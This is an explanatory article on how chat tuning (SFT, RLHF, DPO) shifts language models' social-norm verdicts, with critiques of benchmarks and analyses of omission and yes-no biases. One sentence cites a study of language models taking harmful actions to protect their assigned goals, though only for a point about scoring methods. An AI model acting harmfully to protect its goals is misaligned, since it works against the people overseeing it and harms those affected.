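# How supervised fine-tuning and chat tuning change language models' judgements of social norms

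## What a social norm judgement is and what tuning does to a model

Social norms are a community's unwritten standards of acceptable conduct. They cover how late a guest may arrive, who pays for dinner, and whether a neighbour may run a blender at five in the morning. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer such questions when people ask them for advice. A social norm judgement is a model's answer on whether an act is socially acceptable in a given situation, sometimes in a named country.

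Developers build language models in stages. Pre-training on a very large amount of text produces a base model, which can only continue a text. Chat tuning then turns the base model into a chat model (also called an "instruct" model), which answers questions and follows requests. The two models can give different answers to the same question about a norm. It is hard to measure why they differ and whose norms the chat model ends up closer to, partly because people use "a model's norms" to mean several different things.

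### Verdicts, predictions, values and conduct

When a model is asked whether running a blender at 5am is acceptable, its answer is a verdict. When it is asked what share of people in Japan would find this acceptable, its answer is a prediction, which can be accurate whatever verdict the model itself gives. Averaging its answers to hundreds of questions about privacy, consideration and personal freedom gives a picture of the broad values it expresses. If the model controls the kitchen appliances, the hour at which it starts the blender is an example of its conduct.

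Experiments can easily shift from one of these to another. Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, scored sentences such as "In [Country] getting a divorce is always justifiable", both with and without the country. Adding a country's name changes the judgement from a verdict to something much closer to a prediction. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measure values. They classify many answers to questions like "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" as support, neutral or oppose, and define the model's value on the topic as the average of those stances.

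Conduct is the least studied of the four, and the available evidence suggests that it shouldn't be inferred from the others. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared the values that six models stated with the actions they chose in light of those values, and found a poor match that varied by culture and topic. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found the same kind of gap across 4,941 scenarios, even when the models reasoned explicitly before acting. The actions in that study were generated dialogue, so a model that operates real tools might behave differently.

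Tuning can change any one of these without changing the others. A chat model that has learned not to give personal opinions may stop giving verdicts on abortion but still predict quite well how Poles or Swedes would answer.

### From base model to chat model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pre-training, developers adjust the model so that it gives high probability to the token that actually comes next in billions of passages. These passages include advice columns, novels and forum quarrels, so a model that predicts them well has to pick up how their writers judge conduct, even though no one tells it what is rude. Ramezani and Xu found that the scores of GPT-2, an early base model, correlated strongly with moral ratings from English-speaking online workers, about half of them in North America and Europe. Against national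 survey averages from 55 countries, the correlation for GPT-2 Large was only 0.207. So before any tuning starts, the model already makes moral judgements, and they lean towards those of the people who wrote the text.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Developers collect prompts with good example answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. The quantity that training minimises is

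$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is its example answer, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the collection of such pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that collection. $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model with those weights gives to $y$ after $x$. Lowering the loss means making the example answers more probable.

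The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. In a sixty-token answer about the blender, the word "unacceptable" contributes one of the sixty terms, and the other fifty-nine concern tone, length, hedges and opening phrases. SFT can therefore change a verdict directly, when the examples contain verdicts, or indirectly, by changing how the model answers. If the example answers on touchy subjects all weigh both sides, the model will also weigh both sides of subjects that the examples never mention.

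Preference optimisation trains on comparisons instead. People (or another model) look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In the version that uses Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, developers first train a separate reward model to score answers the way the raters would, and then train the language model to earn high scores. In the form that Bhatia and colleagues give, the loss is

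$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

$\mathcal{D}_x$ is a set of prompts, $y$ is now an answer that the model itself has just written, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for it. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, the reference. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference: it is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new model's own answers. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Bhatia and colleagues describe the reference as the base model, but in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which set out the recipe behind InstructGPT, it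 is the model as SFT left it, and the penalty is there to stop the model from over-exploiting flaws in the reward model. That detail matters for norms, since the penalty then protects whatever verdicts SFT put in place rather than those of pre-training. (The standard InstructGPT models also kept some pre-training loss in the mix, which pulls a little the other way.)

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same target without a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lays out the derivation. For any reward $r$, the model that best trades reward against the KL penalty has a known form:

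$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. Now take the usual model of pairwise choice, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that raters prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards. The awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers and cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from the language model alone:

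$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}$ is the set of comparisons, $y_w$ is the preferred answer ("winner"), $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start of training the model equals its reference, so both ratios are 1 and $\sigma(0)=0.5$. Training then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. A later variant, SimPO, drops the reference, divides each log-probability by the answer's length, and requires a minimum margin between the two answers.

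The formula for $\pi^*$ also shows how much preference optimisation could change a verdict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after SFT a model calls some act acceptable in 10% of its answers and unacceptable in 90%, and that raters' preferences give every "acceptable" answer a reward 0.2 higher. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds of "acceptable" grow by a factor of $e^{2}\approx 7.4$, and its share rises to 45%. With $\beta=1$, the factor is 1.2 and the share rises to only 12%. If the two answers in most training pairs agree on the verdict and differ only in clarity or politeness, the rewards for the two verdicts will hardly differ.

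### Two ways to read a verdict

A base model does not reliably answer questions. Ask it whether an act is acceptable and it may continue with three more questions, as if the text were a questionnaire. *Look at the Text* (2024) gives this as a reason why researchers came to rank the probabilities of the available options instead of reading what such models write. The usual measure today is a difference in log-probability. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) computes it as

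$$\Delta = \log P_{\text{acc}} - \log P_{\text{unacc}}$$

Here $P_{\text{acc}}$ is the total probability that the next token is "Acceptable" or "Yes", capitalised or not, and $P_{\text{unacc}}$ is the total for "Unacceptable" and "No". A positive $\Delta$ counts as "acceptable". Logarithms help because a real shift in a probability near zero would be hard to see on an ordinary scale, and in 59% of that study's examples the probability of "Acceptable" was below 0.1.

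Ramezani and Xu used an earlier form with whole sentences. They completed each statement with five opposed pairs of judgements ("right" and "wrong", "morally good" and "morally bad", and so on), subtracted the log-probability of the last token in one version from that in the other, and averaged the differences over the pairs. The wording of a pair can change what such a formula measures. "Always justifiable" and "never justifiable" end in the same word, so the formula as written compares how expected "justifiable" is after "always" and after "never", which doesn't quite measure whether the model favours the judgement "always justifiable" over "never justifiable".

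A more natural option with a chat model is to let it write its answer and then classify the text, though this also takes some work. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that simple string matching assigned only 55% of answers to the right option. They had to train a classifier on hand-labelled answers to reach 99%.

The two readings can contradict each other, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model is asked whether it is acceptable to arrive an hour late for dinner at a friend's home, and is told to answer with the single word "Acceptable" or "Unacceptable". The base model gives "Acceptable" a probability of 0.15 and "Unacceptable" 0.30, so $\Delta=\log(0.15/0.30)=-0.69$, which counts as unacceptable. After chat tuning, the two words get 0.06 and 0.02, and the remaining 0.92 goes to conversational openings such as "It" or "That". Now $\Delta=\log 3=+1.10$,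 which counts as acceptable. But suppose the chat model then writes 100 answers. Six begin with "Acceptable" and two with "Unacceptable". The other 92 begin conversationally, and 80 of those conclude that arriving so late is unacceptable, while 12 conclude that it is fine. In total, 82 of the 100 answers judge it unacceptable. A researcher who relied on log-probabilities for both models would report that tuning had reversed the judgement, even though a user of the chat model would usually get the same judgement as before.

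A chat model's most probable option letter can differ from the answer it writes. Wang and colleagues compared the two in six chat models, using 414 opinion questions from US surveys, each with its options in ten different orders. The letter and the written answer differed in 66.2% of cases for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals caused much of the mismatch, but a considerable part was unrelated to safety. The mismatch grew when the prompt included a sample question with the answer "C". The 70B model's most probable letter was then "C" about 85% of the time, while its written answers stayed more evenly spread.

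Those models are old, and later results are more mixed. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) found close agreement between token probabilities and generated answers under a format so strict that the model's action followed the answer token in nearly every response. So the mismatch depends largely on how much the model can write before it answers. Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025), in *EvalMORAAL*, scored 20 models both ways against national moral surveys. Written ratings fitted the surveys better than log-probabilities for every model, with an average gain in correlation of 0.098 on one survey and 0.168 on another. However, the models gave their written ratings after a prompt to recall the country's norms and reason step by step, and each rating was an average over five samples. Some of the gain may come from the reasoning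 rather than from the use of written ratings.

Mixing the readings within one comparison is riskier still. In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025), Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues used log-probability scores for the open models but direct numerical ratings for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, whose log-probabilities they could not obtain. They warn that the two kinds of score are not directly comparable, which makes their conclusion that the newer, tuned models fit the surveys better less certain. A study of tuning needs to use the same reading before and after. This is also feasible with text answers, since Bhatia and colleagues got usable ones from base models by adding the word "Response:" after the question.

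### What the tests score

Researchers test norms in several ways, and a score means something different in each. Some tests, such as NormAd, which covers etiquette in 75 countries, use short labelled stories. The Global Study of Everyday Norms supplies graded human ratings from 90 societies, and PACT sets a cultural norm against a user's own preference.

| Kind of test | What the model receives | What the test scores |
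|---|---|---|
| Labelled situations | A short story about someone's behaviour, often with a country or a rule | Share of verdicts that match the label |
| Rules of thumb | A one-sentence norm, such as "It is bad to be late" | Match with annotators' judgement of the norm, or with their estimate of how many people share it |
| Survey questions by country | A topic such as divorce, plus a country's name | Correlation with, or distance from, the national average |
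| Graded appropriateness ratings | An everyday act in a setting, with a rating scale | Closeness to a society's mean rating |
| Norm against preference | A norm and a personal wish that conflict with it | How often the model sides with each |

Most rules of thumb in this field come from *Social Chemistry 101*, for which Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) gathered 104,000 one-line situations from two Reddit forums, the advice column Dear Abby and a collection of short everyday stories. They paid workers to write the norms each situation brought to mind, which produced 292,000 rules of thumb. Each rule consists of an action and a judgement of it, like "It's rude to run the blender at 5am". One situation can prompt conflicting rules. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", the dataset includes both "It is unacceptable to injure a person" and "It is OK to want to take revenge".

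The workers then labelled each rule on a dozen dimensions, including how good or bad the action is, how many people would agree with the rule, how much cultural pressure surrounds the action, and whether it is legal. A single "acceptable or not" label would combine these, even though an act can be morally neutral and still meet strong disapproval. For the good-or-bad label, workers had to record the verdict of whoever wrote the rule, even if they disagreed, and note any doubts under expected agreement. The "correct" judgement in the data is therefore often one anonymous writer's opinion. Of the 137 workers, 89% identified as white and 94% had lived in the United States for ten years or more. Forbes and colleagues limited the project to English-speaking cultures in North America, which is easy to overlook when the rules are used as training data.

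*How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) examines how much depends on who supplies the label. It uses 400 rules of thumb, each with 50 human labels from a pool of 100 US annotators whose age, income and family situation were known. The study asked 11 chat models what portion of people would agree with each rule, with five options from under 1% to over 90%. The annotators had answered a similar question. The models were therefore predicting people's agreement rather than judging the rules themselves. The score for each rule is the number of steps between the model's option and the annotators' most common one, from 0 to 4, with a refusal counted as 4.

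All 11 models were closest to annotators under 40, and nine were closest to those aged 18 to 29. Eight were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, while GPT-4o and both Gemini models were closest to those earning under $30,000. Every model was closest to people who had never married and to people who had no children. These two groups were also the majority of the pool, which may explain part of the result, because a larger group gives a more stable most-common answer. Group size cannot explain the age pattern, since annotators in their thirties outnumbered those in their twenties.

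The annotators also disagreed with one another, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a right answer. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, with 1 meaning that annotators always agree and 0 that they agree no more than chance. The humans scored −0.032, and the models, taken together, scored between 0.109 and 0.155 depending on the prompt. The question had, in principle, a factual answer (some share of Americans does agree that one should help family with money), yet people from a fairly narrow group within one country did not agree on it. When a study reports that a model's answer is half a step from "the human answer", that human answer may be a narrow plurality that a different fifty annotators would have overturned.

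Changing the prompt wording affected the scores as much as changing the model did. Llama-3.1-8B's ratings averaged 0.73 to 0.84 steps from the annotators' with the plain question, but more than 2.3 steps when the options had short descriptions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, however, improved when it was given descriptions in a table. Refusals also distorted the scores. When Llama-3.1-405B declined to rate "It's normal for married couples to have sexual relations", the metric counted the refusal as the maximum distance from human opinion.

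### The World Values Survey and the cultural zones

The judgements of one hundred Americans cannot establish what is acceptable in Morocco or Vietnam, so researchers comparing countries mostly use the World Values Survey (WVS). According to the Center for Political Studies, the WVS has run in waves since 1981 in over 120 countries. The seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022. Combined with its sister survey, the European Values Study, it covers more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries or regions, according to the latter. An eighth wave began in January 2024.

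The survey questions that matter most for norm judgements are a block of 19 on whether something is justifiable, such as divorce, abortion, cheating on taxes, accepting a bribe, or a man beating his wife. Respondents answer from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). Researchers average the answers by country and usually rescale the result to run from −1 to 1, so that a national average of 3.25 becomes −0.5. These attitudes to contested moral matters have little to do with everyday etiquette such as table manners, so a model could match them well and still judge etiquette badly.

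The survey scores used for comparison also depend on how researchers treat missing answers. *Exploring Cultural Variations* describes recoding them as 0 before averaging, on a scale whose lowest real answer is 1, which would make a country look stricter the more of its people declined to answer. *EvalMORAAL* gives missing answers the midpoint, which makes the country look more neutral. The two methods could rank countries differently on homosexuality or suicide, where people's willingness to answer depends partly on culture.

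The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel summarised the values of many countries on a map with two axes, explained in the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023). One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. Acceptance of divorce, abortion and euthanasia rises towards the secular-rational end. The other axis runs from survival to self-expression values and reflects how free people are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives.

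Recent versions of the map group countries with similar positions and histories into eight cultural zones: English-speaking, Protestant Europe, Catholic Europe, Orthodox Europe, Confucian, West and South Asia, Latin America, and African-Islamic. The zones are a convenient summary, and their borders change between versions; a 2017 version had nine, with the Baltic states in their own zone. The African-Islamic zone includes Nigeria, Turkey and Bangladesh, so an average over it can hide differences as large as those between zones. The World Values Survey describes the drift of richer and better-educated societies towards secular and self-expressive values as "emancipatory moral progress", a description that critics consider unfair to countries elsewhere on the map. Researchers can use the map to locate a model's answers without accepting that some positions on it are better than others.

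## Llama models before and after chat tuning, on a school test and on moral dilemmas

The most direct way to find out what chat tuning changes is to ask a base model and the chat model made from it the same questions. Meta publishes its Llama models in both versions, so outside researchers can do this. One study found that the chat model got far more answers right than the base model on a school test of social norms, but another found that the chat model had two biases on moral dilemmas that the base model lacked. Both comparisons depend on how well the base model can answer in the required format, because a model can have learned a norm and still fail to give a usable answer.

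### A test from the school curriculum

*Measuring Social Norms of Large Language Models* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called Social. Its 12,383 multiple-choice questions cover 402 skills and come from IXL, an online learning platform that follows the US school curriculum. One question asks which of four sentences is an example of a law. The right answer is "If the traffic light is red, you must stop", and one of the wrong answers is "You must clean the dishes". Another question asks which sentence states a fact, and the options include "The spinach plant is native to Asia" and "Spinach tastes worse than any other vegetable".

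Few of these questions ask whether an act is acceptable. The traffic-light question tests whether a pupil can tell a law from a household rule, and the 2,315 social studies questions also cover history, economics and geography. The other 10,068 questions, 81% of the total, cover language arts, including rhymes, homophones, capital letters, complete sentences and fragments. Yuan and colleagues include them because they consider communication skills fundamental to social norms. A high score on Social is therefore better evidence of general schooling than of social norm judgement.

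| Model | Social studies | Language arts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 32.2% | 44.7% | 38.4% |
| UnifiedQA-Large (an older question-answering model) | 67.5% | 67.4% | 67.5% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 90.4% | 78.0% | 84.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.9% | 86.9% | 89.4% |

The average gives the two subjects equal weight. Counted by question, Llama-2-70B-Chat gets about 80% right.

Yuan and colleagues report that this chat model improves on its base model, Llama-2-70B, by 38.6% on average. They almost certainly mean percentage points, because in the same paragraph they give GPT-3.5 Turbo's lead in social studies as 24.4% over UnifiedQA-Large and 59.7% over guessing, and both figures are differences in points (91.9 minus 67.5, and 91.9 minus 32.2). On that reading, the base model averaged about 45.6%, only seven points above guessing. If 38.6% were a relative gain, it would have averaged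 about 61%.

They credit the gain to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is preference optimisation with a reward model. They consider RLHF the only notable difference between the two Llama models and conclude that human feedback helps a model understand social norms.

### Norms, or the form of an answer

Meta trained Llama-2-70B-Chat from the base model using SFT and then RLHF. In an appendix, Yuan and colleagues describe the base model as lacking instruction tuning. Their comparison doesn't include a model trained with SFT alone, so it doesn't show whether the gain came from SFT or RLHF.

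The gain may also have nothing to do with norms. The test was zero-shot, meaning the prompt contained no solved examples, and base models do not reliably answer such prompts. The base model scored 45.6%, 22 points below UnifiedQA-Large, a much smaller model trained to answer questions. The 70-billion-parameter base model probably knew at least as much about traffic lights and spinach as UnifiedQA-Large did, but often failed to answer.

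Such failures could lose a model points because of how its answers were scored. A program looked for the phrase "answer is" in the model's output and tried to match what followed to one of the options. If that didn't work, it picked the option with the smallest Levenshtein distance from the output, meaning the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. When the output is long, most of that distance comes from deleting surplus characters, so the program tends to pick the longest option. In the traffic-light question, the longest option is "Only kids 12 and under can order off the kids' menu", which is wrong, so a base model that wrote three sensible paragraphs about laws would probably have lost the point.

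Yuan and colleagues see support for their explanation in the larger improvements in social studies, since they would expect RLHF to teach social perspectives rather than grammar. But social studies questions have 3.4 options on average, against 2.4 in language arts, so guessing scores lower there and a competent model has more room to improve on it. UnifiedQA-Large, which had no RLHF, shows the same pattern, scoring 35 points above guessing in social studies and 23 in language arts. Some of the language questions can also be hard for a model because it reads tokens instead of hearing sounds. Llama-2-70B-Chat earned an exam score of 58 out of 100 on first-grade questions about which word does not rhyme.

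A few extra runs would show whether the base model lacks knowledge of the norms or only struggles with the answer format. The easiest is to show it several solved questions before the real one, each ending in a phrase such as "The answer is (B)". Questions from arithmetic or chemistry would teach the format without giving away any norms. If the base model's accuracy then rose to near 84%, that would mean pre-training had supplied most of the knowledge and chat tuning had mainly taught the model to use it in its answers. If accuracy stayed near 46%, Yuan and colleagues' explanation would look much stronger. Another run could rank the options by log-probability, which needs no written answer but is sensitive to the options' letters and wording.

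A stricter control would be to fine-tune the base model on multiple-choice questions from an unrelated subject and then test it on Social. If a gap remained between this model and the chat model, unfamiliarity with the format could not explain it. Testing a copy of the chat model from before RLHF would show how much RLHF added to the effect of SFT.

Yuan and colleagues' results hint that a model can know more than its test score shows. They raised the chat model's average from 84.2% to 86.1% without further training, by adding helper programs that searched Wikipedia, did calculations and prompted the model to reason step by step. On social studies, removing the step-by-step reasoning lowered the score the most, by 1.5 points. They inferred that the model had already learned some of the fundamentals and needed a better prompt to bring them out. That inference applies even more strongly to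 the base model.

### Leaning towards inaction and towards "no"

Testing whether answers are consistent avoids part of this difficulty, because it needs no answer key. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked people and models about moral dilemmas in several wordings and checked whether the answers agreed with one another. The four chat models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1.

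In the first of four studies, the models and 285 people from a representative US sample answered 22 questions. Thirteen were dilemmas that set the greater good against a moral rule, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. On the dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias than the people did, meaning they more often endorsed doing nothing, whichever outcome that led to. According to *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, an article on the technology news site 404 Media, people chose the altruistic option about half the time in questions about helping others, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant leaving things as they were.

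The second study, with 474 new participants, reworded the dilemmas so that the same decision sometimes called for a "yes" and sometimes for a "no". Most of the models leaned towards "no" under both wordings, but the people did not. In an earlier version of the work, Cheung and colleagues named GPT-4o as the exception. A third study, with 491 people, used everyday conflicts adapted from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", which are much closer to ordinary social norms. The wording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, according to 404 Media, and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

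One of the site's examples shows how a lean towards "no" can reverse a verdict. You are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. The question is worded either as "Do you leave the meeting to help?" or as "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" If a model answers "no" to both, its first answer is against helping and its second is in favour of it.

Some invented numbers make the mechanism clearer. Suppose a model slightly favours helping, with log-odds of 0.5, and has a pull towards "no" worth 1.0 on the same scale. When "yes" means helping, the pull works against helping, the log-odds fall to −0.5, and 38% of the answers favour it. When "no" means helping, the log-odds rise to 1.5 and 82% of the answers favour it. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, a follow-up that uses many of the same dilemmas, separates the two ingredients with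 a sum and a difference:

$$z = p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}} - 1, \qquad b = p_{\text{yes}} - p_{\text{no}}$$

Here $p_{\text{yes}}$ is the share of answers that favour helping when "yes" means helping, and $p_{\text{no}}$ is the share when "no" does. The sum $z$ estimates the model's stance, because the pull cancels out, and the difference $b$ estimates the pull. In the example $z$ is 0.20, a mild preference for helping, and $b$ is −0.44, a strong lean towards "no". The verdict reverses whenever the pull is larger than the preference. Had the model favoured helping with log-odds of 3, the two shares would have been 88% and 98%, so both wordings would have given the same verdict and the pull would have been easy to miss. Huang found that real models gave nearly the same result under both wordings when they had a firm view on a dilemma, but very different results on close calls. A single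 yes/no question is therefore least trustworthy for norms that people disagree about.

### The comparison with base Llama 3.1

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the fourth study, in which Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat model, and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The chat model showed strong omission and yes-no biases, while the base model and Centaur did not. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from fine-tuning models for use as chatbots.

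The base model's lack of bias is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that answered every question at random would also be unbiased. It would give $p_{\text{yes}}=p_{\text{no}}=0.5$, so both the bias $b$ and the judgement $z$ would be zero. An unbiased base model is informative only if its answers also show a stable preference across the dilemmas, which is worth checking because base models have difficulty with direct questions.

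Centaur was trained on the kind of questions and choices that experiments contain, so it had plenty of practice with the answer format, yet it lacked the chat model's biases. This is close to the control that the Social comparison needed. It further suggests that the lean towards "no" comes from something in the content of chat tuning rather than from learning to answer questions alone. However, Centaur learned from human choices, and people have no such lean, so its training might have removed a bias that any other fine-tuning would have left in place. The comparison also does not show whether SFT or preference optimisation is responsible, and it covers only one family of models.

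Maximilian Maier, who co-wrote the study, told Dolan that efforts to make the model behave as the company and its users wanted had induced the biases, and that people's ratings of answers are not enough to detect such problems. This is plausible because, in preference optimisation, raters only compare answers to the same prompt. A cautious "no" can seem sensible in reply to both "do you leave the meeting?" and "do you stay?", but the training data never place the two answers side by side, so the loss does not penalise the contradiction.

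### Inaction, or the word "no"

OMIT, a benchmark from *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), tests omission bias on a larger scale. A language model rewrote each of 680 ambiguous moral scenarios in two versions with the same two possible outcomes. In one scenario, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer, and a friend in the car knows how to put it down humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for instructions, and the question is whether the driver will have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether the driver will stop the friend. Answering "no" leaves the deer to suffer in the first version but lets it die quickly in the second, so a model that answers "no" both times has chosen inaction even though the outcomes are opposite. The omission bias rate is the share of scenarios in which this happens.

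To find hard cases, Lee and colleagues had a model answer as five kinds of moral philosopher, including a utilitarian, a Kantian and a care ethicist. They kept the 218 scenarios in which at least two of these personas consistently favoured opposite outcomes. This selection raises the rates, which averaged about 0.30 across the eight tested models on the chosen scenarios and about 0.17 on a random sample of all valid scenarios.

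| Chat model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.491 | 0.050 | 0.459 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.110 | 0.046 | 0.844 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.550 | 0.009 | 0.440 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.298 | 0.046 | 0.656 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.450 | 0.023 | 0.528 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.063 | 0.227 | 0.710 |

The two Llama models are both chat models from the same generation, yet the small one chose inaction in both versions more than four times as often as the large one. The larger model also had the lower rate in the Gemma and Qwen families. Chat tuning may well introduce the bias, but other things must also affect how strong it is. Lee and colleagues do not claim that size alone explains the difference, since training data and tuning may also have differed, and they did not compare training stages.

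In OMIT, "no" always means inaction, so a model that habitually answers "no" would get the same score as one that prefers inaction. Asking "Will you let your friend go ahead?" in the second version would distinguish them, because inaction would then require a "yes". Cheung and colleagues did vary the wording while holding the act fixed, so they could report two separate biases.

Prompting changed the rates, and the order of steps seemed to matter. The average rate fell when models reasoned before answering, or when they stated a moral principle in one sentence and then applied it. It rose when they gave a tentative answer and then argued against it, or when they had to imagine the mirrored scenario first. Lee and colleagues suggest that whatever reasoning follows rationalises an early inclination towards inaction. The two prompts that lowered the rate also produced more cases of "yes" to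 both versions, so part of the improvement replaced one inconsistency with another.

Other studies suggest that the wording of the answer options itself affects models' choices. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models tend to agree with whatever they are asked, as some survey respondents do. The models leaned towards "no" instead, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. In English, replacing the neutral options A and B with "yes" and "no" increased the number of negative answers by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices were also highly sensitive to changes as small as renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

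Huang's follow-up separated the sources of the yes-no bias in ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, using 1.35 million trials on 20 dilemmas. It independently varied the question's wording, the order of the options and their labels. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, the total contrast between the two wordings was −0.91, on a scale where −1 is the largest possible pull towards "no". About −0.70 of this came from the word "no" and −0.21 from the option's position on the page. When neutral letters replaced the words, almost no pull towards either verdict remained. Turning reasoning on shrank the total contrast by 0.70.

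GPT-5.6 Luna had nearly the opposite profile. It looked almost unbiased on yes/no questions, at −0.08. When the answers were neutral letters, it favoured affirming whatever the question proposed, by 0.42, so it leaned towards approval when asked whether it approved and towards opposition when asked whether it opposed. In a yes/no question, a bias against the word "no" or "yes" can hide or cancel such a preference. Chat tuning therefore does not always produce the bias that Cheung and colleagues found in the chat models of 2024. On NormAd's etiquette stories, models lean towards "acceptable", which a general habit of refusal would not explain.

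A model can contradict itself when forced to answer "yes" or "no" and still judge the dilemma fairly consistently. Huang also had the models answer in their own words, with no options to choose from, and used two other models to record which course of action each answer favoured. These two models agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored. For a typical model, the decisions recorded this way correlated at 0.87 with the ratings it gave on a numerical scale.

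### What a "yes" affirms

A researcher can record a "yes" correctly and still misunderstand what it affirms. Asked "Do you not agree?", an English speaker who disagrees may answer "yes" or "no" and mean the same thing. In Japanese, *hai* ("yes") in answer to a neutral question of this kind means that the speaker does not agree. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) examined how models handle this, using 1.1 million replies from eight chat models in six languages about up to 105 short moral stories. They asked about each act in opposite terms ("wrong" and "right", "support" and "oppose"), and in plain and negative questions. When a reply had to begin with "yes" or "no", they used a fixed rule to interpret the opening word and a separate model to judge what the whole sentence asserted.

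Plain questions worked reasonably well. The opening word contradicted the sentence in 3.3% of replies, and some of those cases were probably mistakes by the judging model. The lean towards "no" remained in all 48 combinations of model and language. It averaged −0.11, and because Huang and colleagues define the bias as half the difference between the two wordings, this is a gap of 22 percentage points.

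After negative questions, the opening word contradicted the sentence it introduced in 31.3% of replies. The scoring rule treated "yes" as affirming the term named in the question, so "yes" to "Do you not agree?" meant agreement. In English, the models' replies fitted that rule 99% of the time after "Don't you think?", but only 22% of the time after "Do you not agree?" or "Do you not oppose?". Across stories, the judgements in the sentences correlated at 0.94 with those in sentences the models wrote freely, whereas the opening words correlated at only 0.67 with the sentences they introduced. A researcher who scored only the first word would have recorded many changes in judgement that had not occurred.

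Huang and colleagues recommend reading the whole sentence, or using neutral letters attached to full statements and balancing the wording and order. Their study and Huang's earlier one tested only finished chat models, so they don't show which training stage produces these habits. Running the same balanced questions on base Llama 3.1 and its chat version, with a few solved examples to help the base model answer, would show whether tuning changes the stance $z$, the answering habit $b$, or both. If only $b$ changed, chat tuning would have altered how the model answers but not the stance on the norm it acquired in pre-training.

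## Judging etiquette in 75 countries: the NormAd benchmark

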